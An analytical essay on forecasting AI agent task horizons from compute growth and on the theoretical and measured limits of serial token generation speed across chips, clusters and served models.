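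**horizon = F(A × C)**

C is training compute, the number of operations in a training run, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms that are twice as good give the same horizon with half the operations. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β**

E is experimental compute, the operations researchers use to try out ideas. More experiments speed up progress, while dividing by A^β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for human or AI labour because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits progress.

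If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute, which means that C and E both grow as fast as the total. Putting this into the first equation gives:

**growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute**

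Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute, A × C, rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, which is possible in this model only if γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen months.

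To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each trained with nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope, γ, in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data. They estimated γ at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

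This evidence covers only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues mostly inferred the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and the line levels off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. One-month horizons (167 working hours) at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer still, with one-week horizons at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

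### The model against the 2026 horizons

Horizons measured in 2026 suggest that these delays are too long. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching 167 hours, or one month of work, would take 5.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is a little over three years, which leads to spring 2029. At four months per doubling, it is less than two years, so agents would reach the one-month horizon around the beginning of 2028, just as OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and the slowdown would hardly delay them. The starting value is noisy, but if the true horizon was only 2 hours, these dates would be just one doubling later, or four to seven months.

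A four-month doubling time also raises a problem for the model. The horizon is now growing about 1.7 times as fast as in the 2025 paper, so the model implies that research compute is also growing about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's projections didn't include that. Perhaps companies have spent more than expected. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the recent acceleration in AI progress to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their explanation would fit the model well.

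The other possibility is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up, which the model assumes does not happen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) looked for evidence of this inside the company. According to Naam's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and judged AI-assisted research likely responsible for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

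Outsiders can't check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

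One version of Whitfill and colleagues' model also includes research labour. With estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6-fold per year, halving compute growth still lowers horizon growth by about 45%. AI agents could add to research labour much faster than hiring does. But if compute had been growing about as fast as the horizon, research labour would have to grow more than fivefold per year to cancel the slowdown completely.

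That may be possible, since the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62% in one month. But spending more on agents doesn't necessarily produce more research, and the agents use compute themselves. This version also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. If researchers have to run large experiments to find out whether an idea works, more agents would help much less. Compute probably still limits horizon growth, but the link is weaker than the simple model implies, and the seven-year delay is a poor basis for planning.

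### A forecast overtaken in weeks

A January 2026 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how quickly these numbers can go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

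In February, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra revised her forecast in March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She didn't take the 12 hours literally because the confidence interval was wide, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite at least once. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours on similar tasks, which requires a doubling about every three months from February's 12 hours.

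Mythos Preview passed the lower end of Cotra's January range within a few months, but METR's existing tasks couldn't show whether her March guess was right. The closest thing to a check is an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, reported by Naam. Based on Anthropic's internal index, Todd estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is above Cotra's January median and well below her March guess.

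Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks will mean much. People can't usefully split up the debugging of a single failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project mostly consists of pieces that different people could work on at the same time. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, they might manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

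### From task length to running time

The horizon trend doesn't show that agents are getting faster. Two agents that solve the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one takes ten times as long, provided both stay within METR's limits on time and tokens.

A longer horizon can still save some time on a fixed task, because the agent fails less often. In the invented example above, the agent had a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1. Suppose each attempt at a two-hour task takes it 30 minutes, and it tries again whenever it fails:

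| 50% horizon | Success on a two-hour task | Average attempts needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 2 | 60 minutes |
| 8 hours | 80% | 1.25 | 38 minutes |
| 32 hours | 94% | 1.06 | 32 minutes |

The horizon grows 16-fold, but the average time falls by less than half, and further growth can save at most another two minutes. The example overstates how well retrying works, since GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. A longer horizon lets agents finish tasks like these, which they otherwise never would.

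As an agent's horizon grows, the hardest tasks it can do take it longer to finish. An agent that works four times as fast as a person needs half an hour for a two-hour task and about 42 hours for a one-month task. With the horizon growing eightfold per year, agents would have to become eight times faster every year to keep these runs from getting longer. Splitting the work among subagents could provide part of this speed-up, especially if Cotra is right that longer projects are easier to divide.

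The link between compute and horizons doesn't imply that more compute makes agents faster either. Whitfill and colleagues counted the compute used for training and experiments, but not the compute used to run the finished models. A larger training run can extend the horizon without making the model generate tokens faster, and if the company uses the run to train a bigger model, each token may take longer.

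## What theory says about the fastest possible text generation

Researchers can estimate a system's maximum serial speed, the tokens per second for a single request, from chip specifications before anyone builds it. Erdil starts his 2025 estimate with a single chip and then adds the delays from splitting the work across many chips.

### One chip

A chip can read the model's weights (another word for its parameters) and do arithmetic with them at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

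**time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second)**

For a single request, reading the model from memory takes far longer than arithmetic, so the first half of the formula sets the speed limit. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to phones. A model with 8 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, so a phone that reads 77 GB per second can generate at most 19 tokens per second, which is about what current high-end phones reach. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates a limit of 145 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip.

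The main example here is a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 16 bits per parameter, like Meta's Llama 3 70B, on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Its weights take 140 GB. An H100 reads 3.3 TB per second, so reading the weights once per token takes 42.4 milliseconds, which allows 24 tokens per second. This single chip is hypothetical, because an H100 only holds 80 GB. With one request, the arithmetic for each token takes 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

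Serving more requests in the same pass fills this idle time. At 42.4 ÷ 0.14 = 303 requests, reading and arithmetic take equally long. This is the best batch size, because a larger one slows every request without making tokens cheaper. Model size cancels out, so the best batch size depends only on the chip and the number of bytes per parameter.

### Many chips

A provider can divide the weights among many chips so that each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, and the layers have to run one after another.

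In his simple model, each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. The chips form a grid, since cutting the weight matrices along both dimensions reduces traffic. With 16 chips, the grid is four by four, and each exchange involves a ring of four chips. The data goes around the ring twice, which takes 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 hops from chip to chip, at about 1 microsecond per hop. For N chips, this gives:

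**time per token = 2h × (√N − 1) + R ÷ N**

R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, here 42.4 milliseconds. h is the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the time per hop, or 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond = 0.32 milliseconds. The batch is assumed to be no larger than the best size, so the arithmetic never takes longer than reading the weights.

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Total | Tokens per second |
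|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 4.6 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 |

Another chip helps only if it saves more reading time than it adds in delay. At the fastest point the two effects cancel, so the derivative of the time with respect to N is zero:

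**h ÷ √N − R ÷ N² = 0, which gives N = (R ÷ h)^(2/3)**

Putting this N back into the formula for the time gives:

**minimum time per token = 3 × h^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2h**

In the example, R ÷ h is 133 and the best number of chips is 26. The minimum time is 4.25 milliseconds per token, or 235 tokens per second (Erdil's table has 234). Under these assumptions, a provider couldn't go faster by buying more H100s. There is little reason to use even 26, since 16 chips reach 93% of the top speed.

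### Faster memory or faster links

The minimum depends more on the delay between chips than on memory bandwidth, because h enters with the power 2/3 and R only with the power 1/3:

| Change | Best number of chips | Minimum time | Tokens per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 4.25 ms | 235 | – |
| Memory bandwidth doubled | 16 | 3.25 ms | 308 | 1.3 |
| Delay per hop halved | 41 | 2.76 ms | 362 | 1.5 |
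| Both | 26 | 2.13 ms | 470 | 2.0 |

Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 has the same effect as doubling the bandwidth. Google's PaLM design can halve the number of exchanges per layer, which has the same effect as halving the delay per hop.

Erdil concludes that communication delay, not memory bandwidth, is the main limit on fast generation. This is true near the top speed, but many providers run well below it. With the number of chips fixed at eight, doubling the memory bandwidth makes the example 1.7 times faster, while halving the communication delay makes it only 1.1 times faster. Measurements on a few chips fit this result. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports that all-reduces took up to 19% of generation time on eight chips with 8-bit weights. Erdil's formula puts this share at 18% for the example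 with 16-bit weights and 31% with 8-bit weights.

The formula also shows how much a bigger model slows generation. Adding layers slows it more than widening them, because extra layers add exchanges as well as weights. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, as it roughly did in one family of models, the minimum time grows with the square root of the parameter count. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. A model ten times as large that uses every parameter for every token should therefore take about three times as long per token on the same hardware.

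### Giving up throughput for speed

In the earlier *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, Jacob Steinhardt (2022) argued that much larger gains are possible, because a provider who accepts a k-fold loss of throughput per chip can generate text k² times as fast. Generation would be four times as fast at twice the cost per token, and a hundred times as fast at ten times the cost.

The argument depends on how arithmetic and data movement shrink when many chips share a matrix multiplication. Each chip holds a square block of the matrix, with m numbers per side, and handles a batch of b requests. Its arithmetic is proportional to m × m × b, and the data it moves is proportional to m × b for the requests and m × m for the weights. If the provider makes both m and b smaller by a factor of k, each chip does k³ times less arithmetic but moves only k² times less data. Moving the data now takes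 longer than the arithmetic, so the multiplication finishes k² times faster and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of the time. The provider also needs k² times as many chips, because the blocks are smaller.

Steinhardt pointed out the weak spot himself: the calculation leaves out fixed delays of a few microseconds per layer. He estimated that a multiplication on a cluster of A100s would take 4 to 5 microseconds, about 1.5 of which are delay. If the total is 4.5 and only the other 3 microseconds shrink, most of the promised gain disappears:

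| Cost per token | Promised speed-up | Speed-up with a fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2.9 times |

Spending more money cannot raise the speed-up above 3. In Erdil's model, adding chips beyond some point even slows generation down, because the delay grows with the number of chips. With k² times as many chips, each ring is about k times longer.

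The two also start from different estimates of the delay. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with the same number of parameters and layers as the H100 example, Steinhardt counted 160 multiplications with a delay of 1.5 microseconds each, or 0.24 milliseconds per token. Erdil's 26 chips make 320 exchanges of about 8 microseconds each, or 2.6 milliseconds per token. Steinhardt's figures give 0.7 milliseconds per token in total, or about 1,400 tokens per second.

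### The estimate of 50 tokens per second

A year before his full model, Erdil had given a much lower figure. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) argues against comparing the brain's firing rates with a chip's clock, which ticks a billion times per second, because a matrix multiplication takes far longer than one tick. On an A100, even the smallest takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the hardware well takes at least 100 microseconds. A large language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in sequence for each token. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second.

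This estimates how fast a provider can generate text while using its chips efficiently. If efficiency doesn't matter, the same reasoning with 4.5 microseconds gives 0.9 milliseconds per token, or about 1,100 tokens per second, not counting communication between chips. The estimate of 50 tokens also assumes about 100 layers, and Erdil noted in the discussion that a model with fewer layers would be faster but worse.

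The estimate of 50 tokens per second has predicted fairly well the speed customers get from the largest models. In Artificial Analysis's measurements, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are 1.2 and 1.6 times as fast as the estimate, on newer chips. The estimate was too low for mid-sized models even in 2024, when the fastest provider on NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second. It was never a physical limit, since OpenAI has now prepared a model to run at about 1,000 tokens per second.

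### What speed costs

In the simple model, going from the lowest cost per token to the highest speed only triples the cost, because the provider can keep the batch at its best size throughout. Erdil calls this result unrealistic. The model assumes that the links between chips have a delay but unlimited bandwidth. With a batch of 100 requests on a machine with eight H100s, limited bandwidth can add about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce, the step in which chips exchange results. With 320 all-reduces per token, that adds about 5 milliseconds, more than the entire minimum time per token in the example. A provider that wants high speed therefore has to shrink the batch, which makes every token more expensive.

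His full model includes this limit. It also replaces the simple hop count with delays from NVIDIA's communication software, where each all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start. It then adds 4 microseconds for launching each multiplication. These fixed costs alone come to 3.5 milliseconds per token for an 80-layer language model. The predicted top speed for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights drops to 152 tokens per second, about half what the simple formula gives.

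Every model then has a curve of speed against cost, and a provider has to choose a point on it. Erdil finds that point by assuming that the value of a token to customers rises with about the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. This relationship best fits prices and speeds in the 2024 market. The table compares the fastest setup with the one that gives such customers the best value, assuming chips cost $2 per hour. Both setups use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass.

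| Model | Fastest (tokens per second) | Best value (tokens per second) | Chips at best value | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |

The best-value setups run at between half and two thirds of the top speed. The fastest setup for Llama 3 70B uses 24 chips for a single request, so a million tokens would cost about $70. That is roughly 260 times as much as with the best-value setup, for 1.8 times the speed.

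Most of that cost goes toward the last few percent of speed. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a limit study by NVIDIA researchers, lowering the speed of the same model from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised the number of tokens generated per watt almost 30-fold, because the system could then serve many users at once. A customer with an urgent task could probably get close to the top speed for far less than the top price, at least when the model has little text to read.

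### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Large parts of each layer consist of separate blocks of weights, the experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts in a layer. This reduces the arithmetic for every token, but how much it reduces the reading depends on the batch. Different requests need different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that any request in the batch needs. If a model uses one in s of its experts per token and the choices are random, then:

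**share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^(batch size)**

With 8 of 256 experts active, s is 32. The chips read 3% of the experts for a single request, 22% for a batch of 8, 64% for a batch of 32, and 96% for a batch of 100. At the batch sizes in the table above, they read nearly all the weights in every pass. *SiFAR* (2026), which proposes a faster all-reduce, gives this as one reason why larger batches slow each token down.

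The design therefore increases speed most when a provider serves few requests at once. If the 70-billion-parameter example read only a tenth of its weights per token, the simple formula would give about 610 tokens per second, 2.6 times as many as before. The gain is much less than tenfold because the number of layers stays the same, and so does the communication delay. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches a higher top speed than Llama 3.1 405B even though it has 1.7 times as many parameters.

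Davies and colleagues get the opposite order, with at most 661 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 776 for Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips. Their formula counts all the model's weights in every pass, even for a single request. This is about right for a large batch but probably makes their top speed for DeepSeek-V3 too low.

Experts also require the chips to have enough memory for all the weights, including those that a given token doesn't use. Google's Ma and Patterson point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that this forces providers to use larger systems with more communication, which reduces the gain in speed.

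### Long contexts

To generate each new token, the chips also have to read the cached results for the earlier text, which matters for agents because their input keeps growing.

Erdil uses Mistral Large 2 as an example, a model with 123 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token. Its cache takes up 360 KB per token of text, so with 100,000 tokens of text, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for each new token. The weights take up 244 GB, so for one request the cache adds only 15% to the reading. But requests in a batch share the weights, while each has its own cache. With more than about seven requests in a batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights, and larger batches no longer make tokens much cheaper. Reading the cache costs at least $6 per million tokens at Erdil's prices.

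A long context therefore makes fast generation more expensive, but still possible. In the limit study, increasing the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers the top speed of Llama 3 70B by about 10% on 128 chips and by 22% on eight.

Developers can also shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of about 60 KB per token, a sixth of Mistral's. This requires more arithmetic, which can replace memory as the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, and adding memory bandwidth would then no longer help.

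### How well the model matches real providers

Erdil compared his results with the speeds and prices that Artificial Analysis listed in 2024. The fastest speeds on NVIDIA chips were about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and about 150 for Llama 3 70B. These are 41% and 64% of the simple model's limits of 966 and 234, which is plausible for companies that also care about cost.

The full model fit the data less well at first, because the leading provider's combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B was better than the model's predicted limit, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar, which can roughly double the speed in his model and brings its predictions into line with the data. He mentioned that providers might instead have written faster communication software than he assumed.

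He says the model predicts many facts without having been fitted to data. That is true of the speed limits but not of the best-value points, because he chose the value customers place on speed to match the market. The model's agreement with providers also doesn't show that communication takes as long as he assumed, because speculative decoding could hide a twofold error.

### What other chips and architectures change

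Newer work contradicts the assumption that each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. Chips in a ring pass data along one after another, but NVIDIA now connects up to 72 chips through switches, so each chip can send its partial result to all the others at once. An all-reduce then needs only one round of waiting, however many chips take part. In *Every μs Matters* (2026), Shen, Korzh and colleagues calculated that this takes at least 1.4 microseconds on NVIDIA's GB200 system, with 0.31 for each of two trips to a chip's own cache and 0.79 for writing to another chip. With new software, they cut the average time for small messages on four chips from 11.0 to 2.4 microseconds. Data on existing software also support this, since *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator fitted to measured times, uses a start-up delay that grows only weakly with the number of chips.

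If each of the 320 exchanges in the H100 example took 2.4 microseconds on any number of chips, communication would take 0.8 milliseconds per token. On 64 chips, reading the weights would take another 0.7 milliseconds, so the model would generate about 700 tokens per second, three times Erdil's limit. There would also be no best number of chips, because each additional chip would reduce the reading time. This estimate is generous, since it applies a delay measured on four chips to 64 and ignores other overhead.

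Davies and colleagues assume something similar. Their model has three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds on large systems, and gives 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips. Erdil's figure of 234 is lower mostly because his formula gives longer communication delays, which would total 6.6 milliseconds on 128 chips, compared with 0.36 milliseconds in their model. The 1.5 microseconds was an optimistic assumption when they published in 2025. The measurements by Shen and colleagues make it look much more realistic, though it is still close to the lower bound.

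Faster exchanges help much less when a system is far from the limit. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B on four chips and a long context, the new software cut the time per token by only 8.7%. If the model made two exchanges in each of its 80 layers, as is usual on a few chips, this saved about 1.4 milliseconds out of around 16 per token. Nearly all of the remaining time must have gone to other work, such as reading the weights and the cache.

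Erdil's model also assumes that chips wait for each exchange to finish before they start reading the next weights. They could use the wait to load some of those weights into their on-chip caches. Each H100 has 50 MB of this cache, and a layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.75 GB, so 35 chips could hold a whole layer. If all the reading fitted into the waiting time, a token on 35 chips would take 3.1 milliseconds instead of 4.4. Erdil mentions this possibility but leaves it out for simplicity.

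Some chips avoid slow memory by keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. Groq's chips read up to 80 TB per second, 24 times as much as an H100. If generation speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, they should generate text about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil reports that they were generally two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA provider. But each chip holds only about 230 MB, so a 140 GB model needs more than 600 of them. According to Ma and Patterson, Groq and Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, later had to add ordinary memory because models outgrew the SRAM.

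Even unlimited memory bandwidth wouldn't remove the delay between chips. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer needs 160 exchanges for each token. On the GB200, each exchange takes at least 1.4 microseconds, so communication takes at least 0.22 milliseconds per token and limits the model to about 4,500 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues conclude that better hardware can take large models past 2,000 tokens per second, but that reaching 10,000 will require smaller models, shorter contexts or methods that generate several tokens at once.

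Hardware designers could also shorten the delay itself. Ma and Patterson suggest using network layouts with fewer hops, and having switches add up partial results on the way. They also suggest that a chip that has waited too long for a message could continue with an old or made-up value, if the quality of the text doesn't suffer.

In the discussion of Erdil's 2024 post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every weight its own multiplier circuit. He estimated that a model could then think roughly a million times as fast as a brain. Erdil replied that a chip with enough multipliers to match a brain would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time a signal takes to cross it at the speed of light would limit the clock to about 300,000 cycles per second. The engineer answered that the circuits would sit on thousands of separate chips with optical links between them. That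 would bring back the delay between chips, and each layer would still need the previous layer's output before it could run.

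## Measured speeds of chips and served models

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, at 30 tokens per second. The Canadian start-up Taalas reaches 17,000 tokens per second with a small model built into the circuits of a chip. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly run at 50 to 100 tokens per second, hardly faster than their predecessors two years ago. Since August, OpenAI has also offered selected customers one of its best models at up to 750 tokens per second, on chips designed for speed.

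### How outsiders measure speed

Artificial Analysis sends the same prompts to every provider every six hours, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and getting the first token back. For a reasoning model, that token is usually part of the reasoning, so Artificial Analysis also records the time to the first token of the answer. The company calls serial speed "output speed".

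A customer can't see how many other requests the provider's chips are serving, so measuring throughput requires a different test. Artificial Analysis loads a hardware system with more and more simultaneous requests. At each level it records the total tokens per second and the speed of the median request.

The definition of output speed changed on 3 November 2026. Speed used to be measured only from the first token onward, but is now measured over the whole request. A model that takes 10 seconds to start and then writes 1,000 tokens in another 10 seconds has a speed of 100 tokens per second by the old definition and 50 by the new one. The old figure used only prompts of 10,000 tokens, while the new one averages over prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and over agent tasks with many rounds, excluding the time spent on tools.

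GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort ran at 67 tokens per second in the early November leaderboard, which still fits the old definition. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* uses the new definition and gives 45. Some of that drop could be ordinary fluctuation, because Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 54 soon after its release.

A provider could also look faster by running test requests in unusually small batches. Artificial Analysis forbids this and repeats its tests from ordinary customer accounts to catch it.

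### Why one rack can have many speeds

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows that speed depends strongly on batch size. It models Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request.

On paper, a single request would run at about 1,150 tokens per second. Epoch AI then compared its formulas with 111 measured runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for every token. Putting these corrections into the formulas, without speculative decoding, gives roughly the following speeds:

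| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each request | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 127 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 4,000 | 69 | 275,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this rack at either 127 tokens per second, the speed of a single request running alone, or 356,000, the total across 10,000 simultaneous requests. Increasing the load from 1 request to 1,000 slows each customer by only 17%, while the rack's total output grows more than 800-fold. Increasing it from 4,000 to 10,000 nearly halves each customer's speed and raises total output by 30%.

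Speculative decoding can roughly triple the speed of generation at a given batch size. To test its upper limit, the developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, ran MiniMax-M2.5 on four chips with a single request and treated every guessed token as correct. Each pass produced three guessed tokens and one more from the model, and the speed reached 326 tokens per second. That is about 82 passes per second, or 12 milliseconds per pass. Real guesses are sometimes wrong, so generation would be slower for customers.

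Long inputs make sharing much less effective. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens when each request has 128,000 input tokens instead of 8,000. Agents often send inputs this long, so a test with short prompts can make a system look much better than it would be for them.

### Chips with external memory, on-chip memory and built-in weights

Several companies have served the same two Llama models from Meta, so chip designs can be compared on models of the same size. The figures for NVIDIA chips are the independent measurements that Erdil used. The others are vendors' figures that the programmer Simon Willison collected in his blog posts on fast models (compiled in Willison 2026).

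| Chips | Date | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, fastest provider | 2024 | about 400 | about 150 |
| Groq | July 2024 | 1,050 | 330 |
| Cerebras | August 2024 | 1,800 | 450 |
| Cerebras | October 2024 | – | about 2,000 |
| Taalas | February 2026 | 17,000 | – |

All speeds are in tokens per second. Willison checked one of them himself and got 1,833 from Cerebras's small model.

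NVIDIA's graphics processors keep the weights in large memory beside the processor. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of this memory, more than 26 times the 500 GB that Kimi K2.6 takes up, which leaves plenty of room for long inputs and large batches. However, reading the weights is slower, and communication between chips adds delays. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), which announces a model that runs on other hardware, describes graphics processors as the cheapest way to generate tokens for general use.

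Cerebras's wafer-sized chip is 57 times as large as an NVIDIA H100, but its fast on-chip memory, which stores the weights, holds only 44 GB. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs four wafers at 16 bits per parameter, and Kimi K2.6 would need twelve even at 4 bits. The memory must also hold the results saved from processing every customer's earlier text.

Cerebras's speed on the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose fourfold within two months in 2024. The gain probably came from software, since the chip appears to have been the same. Cerebras then moved on to larger models, reporting over 1,100 tokens per second for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 in February 2025. In August 2025 it reported 2,000 for a Qwen coding model with 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token.

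Groq also relies on on-chip memory but needs hundreds of its smaller chips to run the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The data company Straive logged the speeds of the models its staff used and put Groq in the fastest group, above 100 tokens per second (*How fast are LLMs in production?*, 2024). Groq's capacity was scarce that year. Straive wanted to pay for more, but Groq had listed its paid plan as "coming soon" for months.

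Taalas has built a chip that comes close to giving every weight its own circuit. The chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, because the model is part of the hardware. It generates 17,000 tokens per second, which is 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. A single exchange between two chips in a GB200 system takes almost as long as one of these layers, so no system that needs several such exchanges per layer could match this speed.

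The model was 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip, and a customer who wants a newer model needs new chips. Taalas also compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits, which tends to make a model less accurate. An outdated model of this size would be of little use to an agent that has to fix real software, however fast it ran. The design will matter more if model progress slows or if Taalas can make new chips quickly.

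### GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, its first model for real-time coding, in February 2026. Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex and runs on Cerebras's wafers. OpenAI gave its speed as more than 1,000 tokens per second, and nine days later its Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, reported over 1,200. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 102 tokens per second, so Spark generates text about 12 times as fast by Sottiaux's figure. Willison had early access and found Spark much faster than OpenAI's other models, though he didn't time it.

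Spark is less capable than the larger GPT-5.3-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 58.4% to the larger model's 77.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*, which means it failed nearly twice as often. It handled only text at launch, and it accepts up to 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex. By default it makes small edits and runs no tests unless the user asks for them. This makes it feel faster, but the user must check more of the work.

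OpenAI also had to cut delays outside the model, which take up a larger share of the total time at such speeds. With half a second of network delay, writing and sending a 200-token tool call takes 4.5 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 0.7 seconds at 1,000, so the delay's share of the time rises from 11% to 71%. OpenAI reports that a permanent connection and other changes cut the overhead per round trip by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the time to first token by half. It planned to use the same connection for its slower models.

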